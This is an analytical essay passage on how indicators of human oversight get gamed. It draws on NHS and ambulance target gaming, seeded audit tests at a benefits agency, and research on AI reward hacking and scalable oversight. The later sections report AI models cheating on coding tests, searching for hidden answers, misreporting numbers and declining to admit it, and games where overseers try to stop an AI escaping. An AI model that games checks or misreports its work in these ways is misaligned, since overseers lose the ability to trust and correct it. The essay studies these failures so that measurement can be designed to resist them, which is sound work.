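*What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes dramatic improvements in the reported figures. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission. In the UK countries without star ratings, the equivalent figures were 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

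Some of the improvement was not real. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported this. The 19-point gap is hard to explain by faulty memory alone. Some hospitals cancelled operations while the government was measuring waiting times, and some made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff could see them within four hours. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

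*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes how common gaming of a response-time target was. Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of potentially life-threatening calls within eight minutes. If times were recorded accurately, there should be slightly fewer calls in each successive interval. Inspectors used the number of calls that took seven to eight minutes to predict how many should take eight to nine, and in some trusts the recorded number was far lower. Staff at about a third of trusts had "corrected" times to bring them under eight minutes.

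The inspectors estimated that the largest corrections to response times improved a trust's performance by at most 6%, while reported performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999. False times alone therefore cannot explain the largest gains. However, trusts also decided which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share ranged from under 10% of emergency calls to over 50%. A trust could raise its score through this choice without altering any times, so the size of the real improvement is uncertain. Performance on less urgent calls, which had no eight-minute target, hardly improved.

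Exposing the false times did not end the practice. Control-room staff at the Wiltshire ambulance trust changed nearly 600 response times for the most urgent calls between April 2005 and July 2006, although inspectors had already identified the trust as one of the worst offenders.

Bevan and Hood point out that a trust that reports meeting its targets may be doing well everywhere, neglecting work that nobody measures, meeting the targets in ways that defeat their purpose, or falsifying data. The government could not tell from the target figures which of these was happening. Bevan and Hamblin suggest recording, alongside response times, how often ambulance crews restart a patient's heart after cardiac arrest. If crews arrived sooner but restarted no more hearts, someone should find out why.

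### A design procedure

Manheim's process starts with understanding the system and its goals and ends with a plan to revisit the metrics. A version for indicators of human influence could have six steps.

1. State the counterfactual. For the benefits agency, this is how many awards would have been different if the officials had judged the cases differently, and how much claimants would have gained or lost. Manheim warns that no metric can capture an incoherent goal, so if ministers disagree about whether speed matters more than accuracy, they should settle that first.

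2. Write down the cheapest way to satisfy each indicator without any human influence. Manheim calls this "pre-gaming". For the sign-off share, the cheapest way is a line of code that enters an official's name. The designer could ask the agency's own officials to help, since they know the shortcuts.

3. Prefer indicators for which the cheapest way is real influence. If officials cannot predict which files contain planted faults, the easiest way to catch them may be to read every file. The designer should be careful about fixing a weak indicator with extra rules. Manheim gives the example of a school that counts classroom hours and so discourages lesson planning. If it then requires fixed hours of planning too, teachers lose the freedom to decide what would help their pupils most.

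4. Add cross-checks under different control, as economists did when they compared official statistics with online prices and night lights.

5. Separate measurement from reward where possible. For example, an agency could use detection rates to pair struggling offices with successful ones instead of to set bonuses.

6. Plan for replacement. Manheim recommends a fixed date for review and a list of events that would trigger an earlier one. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose something similar for AI agents in banks. Evidence that an agent is reliable would expire after a set period, or sooner if the bank changed the underlying model in a way that could affect its behaviour.

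Governments do revise indicators, though not always according to a plan. England's four-hour target is an example. According to *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care; a review study*, the target rose from 90% of patients to 98% by 2005, fell to 95% in 2010 after a change of government, and became one of several indicators in 2011. An agency that replaces an indicator should use the old and new ones together for a year, or it will not know whether a change in the figures reflects a change in its work.

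Manheim also lists properties that a good metric should have: low cost, available data, quick feedback, simplicity, fairness, the trust of those involved and resistance to corruption. These properties conflict. The sign-off share is cheap, immediate and simple, but very easy to corrupt. Seeded tests are harder to corrupt but cost more, give slower feedback and may seem unfair to officials.

Manheim's strategies against gaming involve similar trade-offs. Using several different measures (diversification) makes neglect harder to hide but adds cost and complexity. Secrecy tends to become less effective as people work out what the evaluator rewards. Choosing measures after the event (post hoc specification) can look arbitrary, so Manheim suggests publishing the full set in advance and letting an uninvolved third party drop or reweight some later. An agency would then gain less from gaming a measure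 that might not count. Randomization can also serve as an experiment. If a ministry assigned different indicators to different offices by lottery, it could see which indicators distorted the work most.

### Whether to attach consequences

Bevan and Hamblin give a strong argument against separating measurement from reward. They think people are unlikely to take a measurement system seriously if nobody has a reason to game it, and so it will not improve anything. Scotland published reports on clinical outcomes that deliberately avoided ranking hospitals, and evaluations found that hospital staff rarely used the reports. They also cite an experiment in Wisconsin by Judith Hibbard and colleagues. Hospitals whose results the researchers publicised made significantly greater efforts to improve than hospitals that received a private report or no report.

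Evidence from Australia is consistent with this. *New Zealand's emergency department target* notes that the effects of Australia's four-hour target varied considerably between states, depending on how much each state government emphasised it.

The agency's overseers could attach consequences only to indicators that the agency does not control, and use the agency's own records to find out what went wrong. They could also set a minimum standard instead of rewarding every extra point, which Manheim recommends to limit pressure on a metric. Neither arrangement is secure, because a diagnostic measure can acquire consequences and a threshold can become a target. British schools used a phonics check to identify children at risk of reading difficulties, but it soon became a way to grade teachers. Manheim cites limits on flight crews' working hours, which airlines came to treat as targets to get as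 close to as possible.

### How a seeded test works

Airport security provides a precedent for seeded tests. Screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons that almost never appear, so their ordinary work provides little evidence of how many they would catch. "Threat image projection" software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real bag. After the screener responds, the software displays a message that the threat was fictional, so the test also provides practice.

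The base rate is the share of cases that are faulty before the auditor plants any. At the benefits agency it is 1%, so an auditor would have to re-examine about 20,000 files to see how officials handled 200 real faults. She can instead plant 200 faulty files over the year, which raises the share of faulty files only from 1% to about 1.2%. Planting 10,000 would raise it to 10% and would probably make officials more alert than usual. In a 2005 laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images for a target missed about 30% of targets when 1% of images contained one, but only about 7% when half did.

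Suppose officials catch 160 of the 200 planted faults, a detection rate of 80%. Chance affects this figure, because another 200 files might have given a different result. The auditor can express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test:

80% ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 80% ± 5.5 points

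The interval runs from 74.5% to 85.5%. With 50 planted files the margin would be about 11 points, and with 800 it would be under 3, so halving the margin takes four times as many files. If the agency has forty officials, each sees only five planted files a year. An official who catches four of her five could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. The test can therefore assess the agency but is far too imprecise to rank individual officials.

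The interval also does not show how much harm the missed faults cause. Suppose 100 of the agency's 1,000 real faults a year are wrongful refusals that each cost a claimant £3,000, and the other 900 are errors that cost £20 each. Officials who catch 20 of the refusals and 780 of the small errors detect 80% of the faults, but the faults they miss cost claimants £242,400. If they instead catch 90 refusals and 710 small errors, they still detect 80%, but the missed faults cost £33,800. The auditor should therefore plant both kinds of fault and report a separate detection rate for each. With 100 files of each kind, a rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

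The test must not cause harm, so if an official approves a planted refusal, the software has to stop it before anyone loses a payment. Similarly, the dangerous command in Anthropic's study of Claude Code users could not run. Officials could also catch every planted fault by rejecting every file, so the auditor has to check how many sound recommendations they reject.

### Failures of will and authority

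A seeded test can show that an official noticed a fault even if the agency would never have corrected it. A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raised this problem and added that organisations may respond too slowly to faults they have correctly identified. The commenter also said that such tests concentrate on failures that designers expect and can easily turn into tests.

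An auditor could extend the test to cover some of these failures by leaving a planted file in the system after an official flags it, then recording whether a manager changes the award and how long this takes. The software would block only the final payment. The extended test would expose a supervisor who routinely overrules officials, or a system that settles claims before anyone reads the officials' comments.

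Unwillingness to correct errors is harder to test, because an agency loses nothing by correcting an invented claim, while correcting a real one may mean admitting liability and reopening thousands of similar cases. Managers who recognise the invented claim, or who handle small cases well, will pass. The auditor also needs to follow real files that officials have flagged and check whether the payments change.

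### Five indicators for the benefits agency

Hsu and colleagues list evidence that could show whether people really review an AI agent's actions: approval latency (how long reviewers take), how often they edit or reject proposals, whether the screen shows them what an action will affect, the quality of a sample of their reviews, and seeded tests. If the logs show that reviewers accept everything by reflex, the bank would have to classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings imply. The proposal is a working draft that leaves open which patterns in approval logs indicate careful review and whether seeded tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work.

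The set below adapts this list to the benefits agency. It omits the sign-off share and adds an indicator of whether the agency acts on what officials find.

| Indicator | Likely gaming move | Cross-check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted faults that officials catch | Officials learn to recognise planted files | Share of real faults corrected, estimated by outside reviewers |
| Median time officials spend on a file | Officials leave files open while doing something else | Paid hours per file, from the tax authority's payroll records |
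| Share of recommendations that officials change materially | Officials make needless changes to sound recommendations | Outside judgement of whether a random sample of changes improved the awards |
| Share of issued awards that outside reviewers find faulty | The agency lobbies for a narrower definition of a fault | Share of appeals that claimants win at an independent tribunal |
| Share of flagged faults that lead to a corrected payment within ten days | Managers discourage officials from flagging difficult cases | The treasury's payment records and a confidential survey of officials by an ombudsman |

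Some cross-checks can prove a figure false. Suppose the agency reports a median review time of ten minutes, and payroll records show that its two officials work 3,750 hours a year between them. If the median were correct, at least half of the 100,000 files would have taken ten minutes or more, which would require at least 8,333 hours, more than twice what the officials worked. If the agency had forty officials, the hours would be sufficient, but payroll records could not show whether anyone read the files.

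Other cross-checks are weaker. Many claimants with faulty awards never appeal, so a low number of successful appeals does not by itself show that awards are sound. The share of appeals that succeed can rise because awards have become worse or because better lawyers have started to help claimants.

### When every figure looks acceptable

The invented results below all meet the standards that an overseer might set for the agency's 100,000 recommendations.

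| Indicator | Acceptable result | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults caught | At least 70% | 80% (160 of 200) |
| Median review time | At least 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Recommendations changed materially | 0.2% to 2% | 0.3% (300) |
| Issued awards found faulty | At most 1% | 0.7% (14 of 2,000 sampled) |
| Flagged faults corrected within ten days | At least 90% | 95% |

The rows contradict each other, though an overseer who checked each one separately would pass the agency. If 0.7% of all awards are faulty, about 700 faulty awards reached claimants. Even if all 300 of the recommendations that officials changed were faulty and the changes corrected them, officials corrected only 300 of about 1,000 faults (the 300 plus the 700 that reached claimants), or 30%. If they had caught 80% of real faults and the agency had corrected 95% of those, the correction rate would have been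 76%.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A sample with 14 faulty awards out of 2,000 is consistent with about 380 to 1,170 faulty awards in total. Even if there were only 380, officials would have corrected at most 300 out of 680, or 44%.

Officials may recognise planted files, the planted faults may be easier to catch than real ones, or the outside reviewers may be stricter than the auditor, so the disagreement doesn't prove that anyone gamed the test. She could investigate by planting copies of real faults that officials had missed, with the names and dates changed. If officials catch about 30% of these, the earlier planted faults were probably too easy, but if they catch 80%, they are probably recognising the tests.

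Comparing indicators also produces false alarms. Five indicators make ten pairs. If the comparisons are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. A stricter threshold of 0.5% per comparison reduces this to about 5%, but makes real problems harder to notice. The overseer should decide in advance which comparisons matter most.

Combining the five results into one score would remove the alarm. Manheim notes that aggregation makes it harder to find the truth by comparing different measures. Hsu and colleagues keep their measures separate and set minimum results, so that a high average cannot compensate for a critical failure.

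### Why more indicators may not help

Suppose the agency has a 20% chance of successfully faking any one indicator. If it has to fake each of the five separately, and the attempts are independent, its chance of faking all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if it also has a 10% chance of finding a single action that moves all five, its chance of success is at least 10%. Adding another 45 indicators that the same action can move would not lower that minimum.

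Manheim's example is a school system that tests pupils in more subjects to get a fuller picture of their learning. If pupils can cheat on the tests, adding subjects does not help. At the benefits agency, the review time, edit rate and rejection rate may all come from the same software. A single update could fake all three as easily as one, by holding every file open for ten minutes, changing a word in each letter and recording an occasional rejection.

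To check whether one action could affect several indicators at once, the designer can draw a grid with possible actions as rows and indicators as columns, and mark which indicators each action would affect. An update to an agency's software, for example, would affect review time but not a tribunal's decisions. If one minister appoints the auditor, the outside reviewers and the ombudsman, though, pressure from that minister could affect most of the set. The designer should then change who makes the appointments instead of adding another indicator.

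Redundancy also fails when the checkers share a mistake. If the auditor, the reviewers and the tribunal all rely on the same guidance, and it overlooks people with irregular wages, they may all accept the same bad awards as correct. Their agreement would look like strong confirmation, although all three judgements depend on one document.

### Cost, burden and fixation on metrics

Suppose each of the 200 planted files takes two hours to write and 45 minutes for an official to review, and outside reviewers spend 45 minutes on each of 2,000 awards. The total is 2,050 hours a year, under 3% of the 75,000 hours that forty officials work. At £30 an hour, the checks would cost £61,500, so they would pay for themselves if they helped officials prevent 21 more of the refusals that cost £3,000 each.

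The objection is much stronger for the agency with two officials. They would spend less time on the planted files, but the audit would still take about half as many hours as their year's work. The ministry could use smaller samples and accept wider margins. It might also decide to spend the money on more officials first, since it is clear without an expensive test that two minutes is too little time for a complicated claim.

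Five extra files a year add little to an official's workload. Fear of the tests may be a larger burden, particularly if managers punish people who miss a seeded fault. Hsu and colleagues say that seeded tests and approval logs need labour protections and safeguards against punitive misuse. There is also a statistical reason for this protection, since a result based on five files has a wide interval. Managers could tell an official which fault she missed, so that she learns from it, without recording it in her personnel file.

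Critics of metrics have a more basic objection, that constant measurement can make officials care about the figures instead of the claimants. Manheim takes this seriously and cites research by Imran Rasul and others, which found that the civil service is more effective when officials have autonomy, which is hard to combine with extensive measurement. He also argues that introducing a mediocre measurement system too early is often much worse than having none.

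People could still sign decisions they have not reviewed if measurement were dropped, but an overseer does not have to rely on numbers alone. Bevan and Hood recommend combining performance data with unannounced visits and face-to-face questioning. They think a visit might have uncovered the high death rate in children's heart surgery at a hospital in Bristol, because staff there were distressed by what was happening. An inspector at the benefits agency could ask an official to explain a few of the previous day's decisions and to describe what happened the last time she disagreed with the AI system.

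## Whether indicators can withstand optimizers more capable than the measurers

An inspector who questions an official about yesterday's decisions has a fair chance of finding out whether the official read the files. Her chances are worse against an AI system that understands the files, the inspection and her own habits better than she does. A pessimist can argue that every indicator eventually fails against such an optimizer, from four premises:

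1. Every usable indicator leaves some way to raise it without increasing human influence.
2. More capable optimizers are better at finding those ways.
3. Less capable measurers cannot detect and repair the failures in time.
4. Somebody or something keeps pushing the indicator upwards.

If all four hold, the indicator eventually stops tracking human influence, however well it is designed. Researchers have proved versions of the claim that indicators leave such openings, and have measured how AI systems exploit them and how well weaker checkers perform, mostly in programming, mathematics and games. Nobody has tested the whole argument on an indicator of human influence, so its application to governments and companies is still conjecture.

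### Proxies that never reward a change for the worse

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without doing what its designers wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define precisely when this is possible for an agent that chooses among policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. A proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true goal. An unhackable proxy never does this, though it may score two policies equally when one is better.

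Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. The robot can gain a point on it by cleaning one of those rooms instead of the kitchen, but this leaves the owner no worse off.

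This protection disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The first policy scores 1 point on the proxy and the second averages 0.9, but the first is worth 1 point to the owner and the second averages 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy either gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless, or ranks all policies exactly as the goal does. A policy's average score depends linearly on how often it takes each action in each situation, so each measure rises in one fixed direction across the space of these frequencies. On a map where the goal rises towards the north and the proxy towards the north-east, someone who walks east-south-east gains on the proxy and loses on the goal. Such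 a path is missing only if both measures rise in the same direction or one of them is flat. The result still holds if the agent is limited to policies that are nearly optimal, or nearly free of randomness, because it can still make small changes in every direction.

The result is different if the agent must choose from a finite list. Suppose the law allows the benefits agency only three ways of working, which give its officials a true influence of 10, 50 and 60. A proxy that scores them 0, 1 and 1 is unhackable. But it doesn't distinguish between the two better arrangements, and to construct it, the regulator needs to know something about the true order of the three.

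*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing technical condition to the theorem on finite lists, which holds only if the policies do not all lie on one line in the space of frequencies. It also extends the analysis to agents that plan with an imperfect model of the world. For these agents, even a finite list does not guarantee a useful model that is safe from exploitation, although a relaxed form of safety holds if they do not plan too far ahead.

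Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the true ranking of just two policies, even when the difference is tiny and an agent may never find it. The proof therefore supports the claim that a way to game the proxy exists whenever the agent has enough freedom, but it gives no reason to think that the effect is large or that the agent can easily find it.

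### When the proxy leaves something out

Another proof, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), concerns how much damage an incomplete proxy can do. The paper models a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot that optimizes only some of them. In its example, the designers of a recommendation system value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system maximizes only the first two. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The values below are invented to fit that limit.

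| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while the total rises at first and then falls below its starting value. Designers who checked the total only halfway through would conclude that the proxy worked well.

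In the table, diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes the total below any given level. The proof assumes that the robot keeps optimizing as far as it can, that it cannot raise one attribute forever without lowering another, and that these trades eventually stop being worthwhile. A legal minimum for the omitted attributes would limit the damage.

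They also prove that two remedies work within the model. The designers can require the robot to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that gains on a suitable proxy are real gains, but this means protecting attributes they may not have identified. They can also keep updating the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the moment. This works if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the updates and reduces an omitted attribute only when it gains something by doing so. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome. The robot must also not interfere with people's ability to change the proxy.

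None of the five indicators proposed for the benefits agency directly measures how well officials could assess claims if the AI system failed. If practicing this skill takes time away from measured work, an optimizer would let it decline. Overseers could help preserve it by requiring officials to assess some claims without the system. Waiting to add an indicator until the skill starts to decline would be too late if most of the experienced officials leave between two reviews.

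### The rise and fall of the true score

Experiments have produced the same pattern of improvement followed by decline. The classic measurement is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in sufficient numbers, so they used a large AI model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true ones. They then trained smaller models to imitate these scores and used them as proxies.

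One way to optimize against a proxy is best-of-n sampling, in which an AI system writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. As n grows, the chosen answers move further from the system's ordinary answers. Let d be this distance (the square root of a standard statistical measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The true score, counted from its starting level, followed this curve:

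true score = d × (a − b × d)

Here a is the initial rate of improvement and b determines how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true score is 1.6 at d = 2, peaks at 2.5 at d = 5, and returns to zero at d = 10. Beyond d = 10, the answers are worse than they would be without any optimization.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, the curve was d × (a − b × log d). Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their errors did less damage. Gao and colleagues also calculated that, if a and b stayed the same, training a fresh proxy at each of k stages of reinforcement learning would add b × d × log k to the final score. With b = 0.1, d = 5 and four stages, the gain would be about 0.7.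 The calculation supports Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's advice to keep updating the proxy.

These results date from 2022 and come from models in the GPT-3 family. They exclude adversarial behaviour, which Gao and colleagues warned might abruptly break the trends.

### Whether capability makes gaming worse

Gao and colleagues also compared AI systems of two sizes and found that the larger one did not overoptimize more. Newer experiments also only partly support the premise that more capable systems game more.

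*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small tool for reading data to the core of an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that combined those features. They scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. All the models scored lower on the hidden tests, where weaker models did much worse than stronger ones. The gap between the two scores tended to grow with program size. At the 90th percentile, near the worst end of the results, it grew by about 27 percentage points for a tenfold increase in size. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

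Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking. Some of it may be ordinary failure, since features that work separately often fail together. But in one case an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorized the test inputs. Someone who sees only the visible score cannot tell the two kinds of program apart.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether models would still try to find the answers to coding problems when the answers could not leak. Nearly every model tried, mostly on the hardest problems. They searched the project's history for the official fix and sometimes searched the rest of the file system for hidden tests.

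Together, the two studies suggest that a capable system has less need to cheat on tasks it can do honestly. This offers little reassurance about indicators of human influence. A more capable system can write correct code with less effort, but its ability does not reduce the time an official needs to read a file, and it may become easier to pretend that she has read it.

Training probably matters as well as capability, because leading models differ greatly in how often they cheat. On a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The security company Gray Swan measured rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic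 models bypass evaluation systems less often* reported that models from those two companies took the top seven places in Gray Swan's comparison. Low rates may partly reflect models' ability to recognise tests. In a tentative experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line stating that Claude Fable 5.2 was in a benchmark, and its cheating rate in one test fell from 34% to 7%.

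*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) provides some evidence of the abrupt changes that Gao and colleagues feared. In its experiments, visible reward hacking appeared only once models had developed a measurable grasp of how their evaluator worked, and both appeared only above a certain model size. Tests on smaller models might therefore give no warning of reward hacking in larger ones.

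Much of this evidence comes from artificial settings. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two earlier studies of reward hacking and found a consistent but weak positive signal. In one, models that had practised on increasingly gameable tasks then rewrote their own reward functions in fewer than 1% of cases. The review concludes that models can clearly behave in these ways, and the main uncertainty is whether they would do so under natural conditions.

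### Weaker judges of stronger systems

Measurers can use AI too, which challenges the pessimistic argument's further assumption that they cannot keep up. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind. They trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it for convincing a judge, a smaller and weaker model, that its answers were right. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. Accuracy rose at first, but then the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

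The researchers then added a critic, the same model in a different role, which earned a reward when the judge rejected the answer. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer. Kenton and colleagues consider this more important than the higher peak, because without correct answers nobody can tell when to stop training.

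In early runs, the critic also gamed the judge by writing longer and longer criticisms. It won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limiting each criticism to 150 words solved the problem but sometimes left too little room for a useful explanation. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, this kind of training probably leads to gaming the judge by default.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models play games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent, and gave both sides Elo scores, which chess players also use. The overseer's chance of winning is:

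1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's score − overseer's score) / 400))

An overseer who is 400 Elo points behind in a particular game wins about 9% of the time. A 400-point gap in general ability can have a larger or smaller effect than this, depending on how much that ability helps each side in the game.

Engels and colleagues also considered a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Each step is easier than one large step, but every step has to succeed. For example, if one large step would succeed 30% of the time and each of three smaller steps succeeds 80% of the time, the chain's chance of success is 0.8³, or about 51%. The table gives their estimates for a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

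| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The 51.7% in Debate is barely better than chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The estimates fall further as the opponent becomes stronger, but they come from lines fitted to single games, and nobody ran the chains. The experimenters also told the models to act as opponents, and the games are much simpler than real oversight.

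The differences between the games are more encouraging. In Debate, extra ability helped judges but did not help debaters win. In Backdoor Code, it helped the attacker more than the overseer. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend oversight tasks in which ability helps the overseer more than the opponent.

### The regress of AI-assisted measurement

An auditor who uses an AI system to check the benefits agency has to decide whether to trust that system. If she asks a second AI system to check the first, she has to decide whether to trust the second. Several methods for supervising advanced AI rely on such chains, including recursive reward modelling, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as using models that predict human preferences to help train more capable models, and so on. An early error could spread to every later model.

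Researchers who measure reward hacking already face this problem. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) calls current methods underdeveloped because they often rely on AI judges to inspect a model's written reasoning afterward. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety told IT Brew that training may also inadvertently teach models to evade monitors.

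Human readers can be a weaker check than a grader. When peralice skimmed the attempts that a grader had marked as cheating, Claude Fable 5.2's explanations seemed so honest that the grader appeared to be wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code.

The regress stops wherever people can check something directly. The auditor can re-examine a random sample of files by hand, or test her AI system on planted faults. If it finds 198 of 200, she has good evidence about how well it detects faults of that kind, but none about faults too subtle for her to plant or recognise. Those faults become more important as the AI system making the recommendations improves.

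The amount of AI output to check is another obstacle. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using methods such as debate to supervise its systems in production. It also found no research on how people could oversee very large volumes of AI output, such as the code from automated AI research.

### Checks that need less ability

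A checker does not always need to be as capable as the optimizer. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. *The Oversight Game* (2025) explains that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a similar result for some debates between AI systems. In these debates, both the system arguing for an answer and the one verifying it can finish in a manageable amount of computing time. The paper also cites experiments in which weak models judged strong ones successfully in some settings but failed when the ability gap was too large.

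Only some claims about an award are easy to check. If the AI system recommends a refusal because of a particular letter, the official can read that letter, but if the stated reason is that nothing in the file supports the claimant, she has to read the whole file. The auditor's task is harder still, because whether the official influenced the award depends on what would have happened otherwise, and no single document can show that.

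Physical and financial traces offer a different kind of protection, because the cost of faking them does not depend on how clever the optimizer is. Suppose the agency with two officials wants its payroll records to show forty, and must pay £10,000 a year in tax on each invented salary. The deception costs £380,000 a year, whether a person or an AI system plans it. The agency can still afford this if skipping the reviews saves it £1 million. A capable optimizer might also find a cheaper way, such as persuading the ministry to stop comparing the agency's figures with payroll records.

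### From one agent to many institutions

The theorems concern one agent that maximizes one score, whereas indicators of human influence cover many institutions with different aims. Laws, budgets and employment contracts restrict what a benefits agency can do, but the agency can still change how long officials spend on each kind of file, and such small changes can be enough to make a proxy hackable. Restricting agencies to a short list of approved procedures would bring them closer to the case in which useful unhackable proxies exist, but it would also stop them from adapting when a procedure worked badly.

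Unlike the agents in the theorems, institutions also have rivals, employees and critics who may benefit from exposing a false figure. But competition can select for institutions with good figures and weak oversight, even if no manager intends it. Neither proof shows which effect is stronger.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight an organization needs and the oversight it achieves. An organization with enough experts and monitoring tools can still have a large gap if it neglects to use them or decides that using them costs too much.

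Another possible defence, recommended by Skalse and colleagues, is to restrict either the available policies or the amount of optimization. AI developers can limit optimization by ending a training run early, but they need some independent evidence of how well the goal is being met to know when to stop. A regulator cannot stop companies from trying to improve their scores, but she can weaken their motive with smaller rewards or minimum standards.

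An indicator that people watch but do not reward may be under little optimization pressure, and the theorems about optimizing a proxy do not imply that it will fail. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result may still apply to human influence itself. A company that maximizes profit is optimizing a proxy that omits its employees' influence over decisions. If preserving that influence costs money, the influence may decline, and an unrewarded indicator could record the decline accurately. The result applies here only by analogy, because no company optimizes without limit and laws can prevent the worst outcomes. Once a government uses the indicator to tax or penalise companies, the theorems become relevant to the indicator too.
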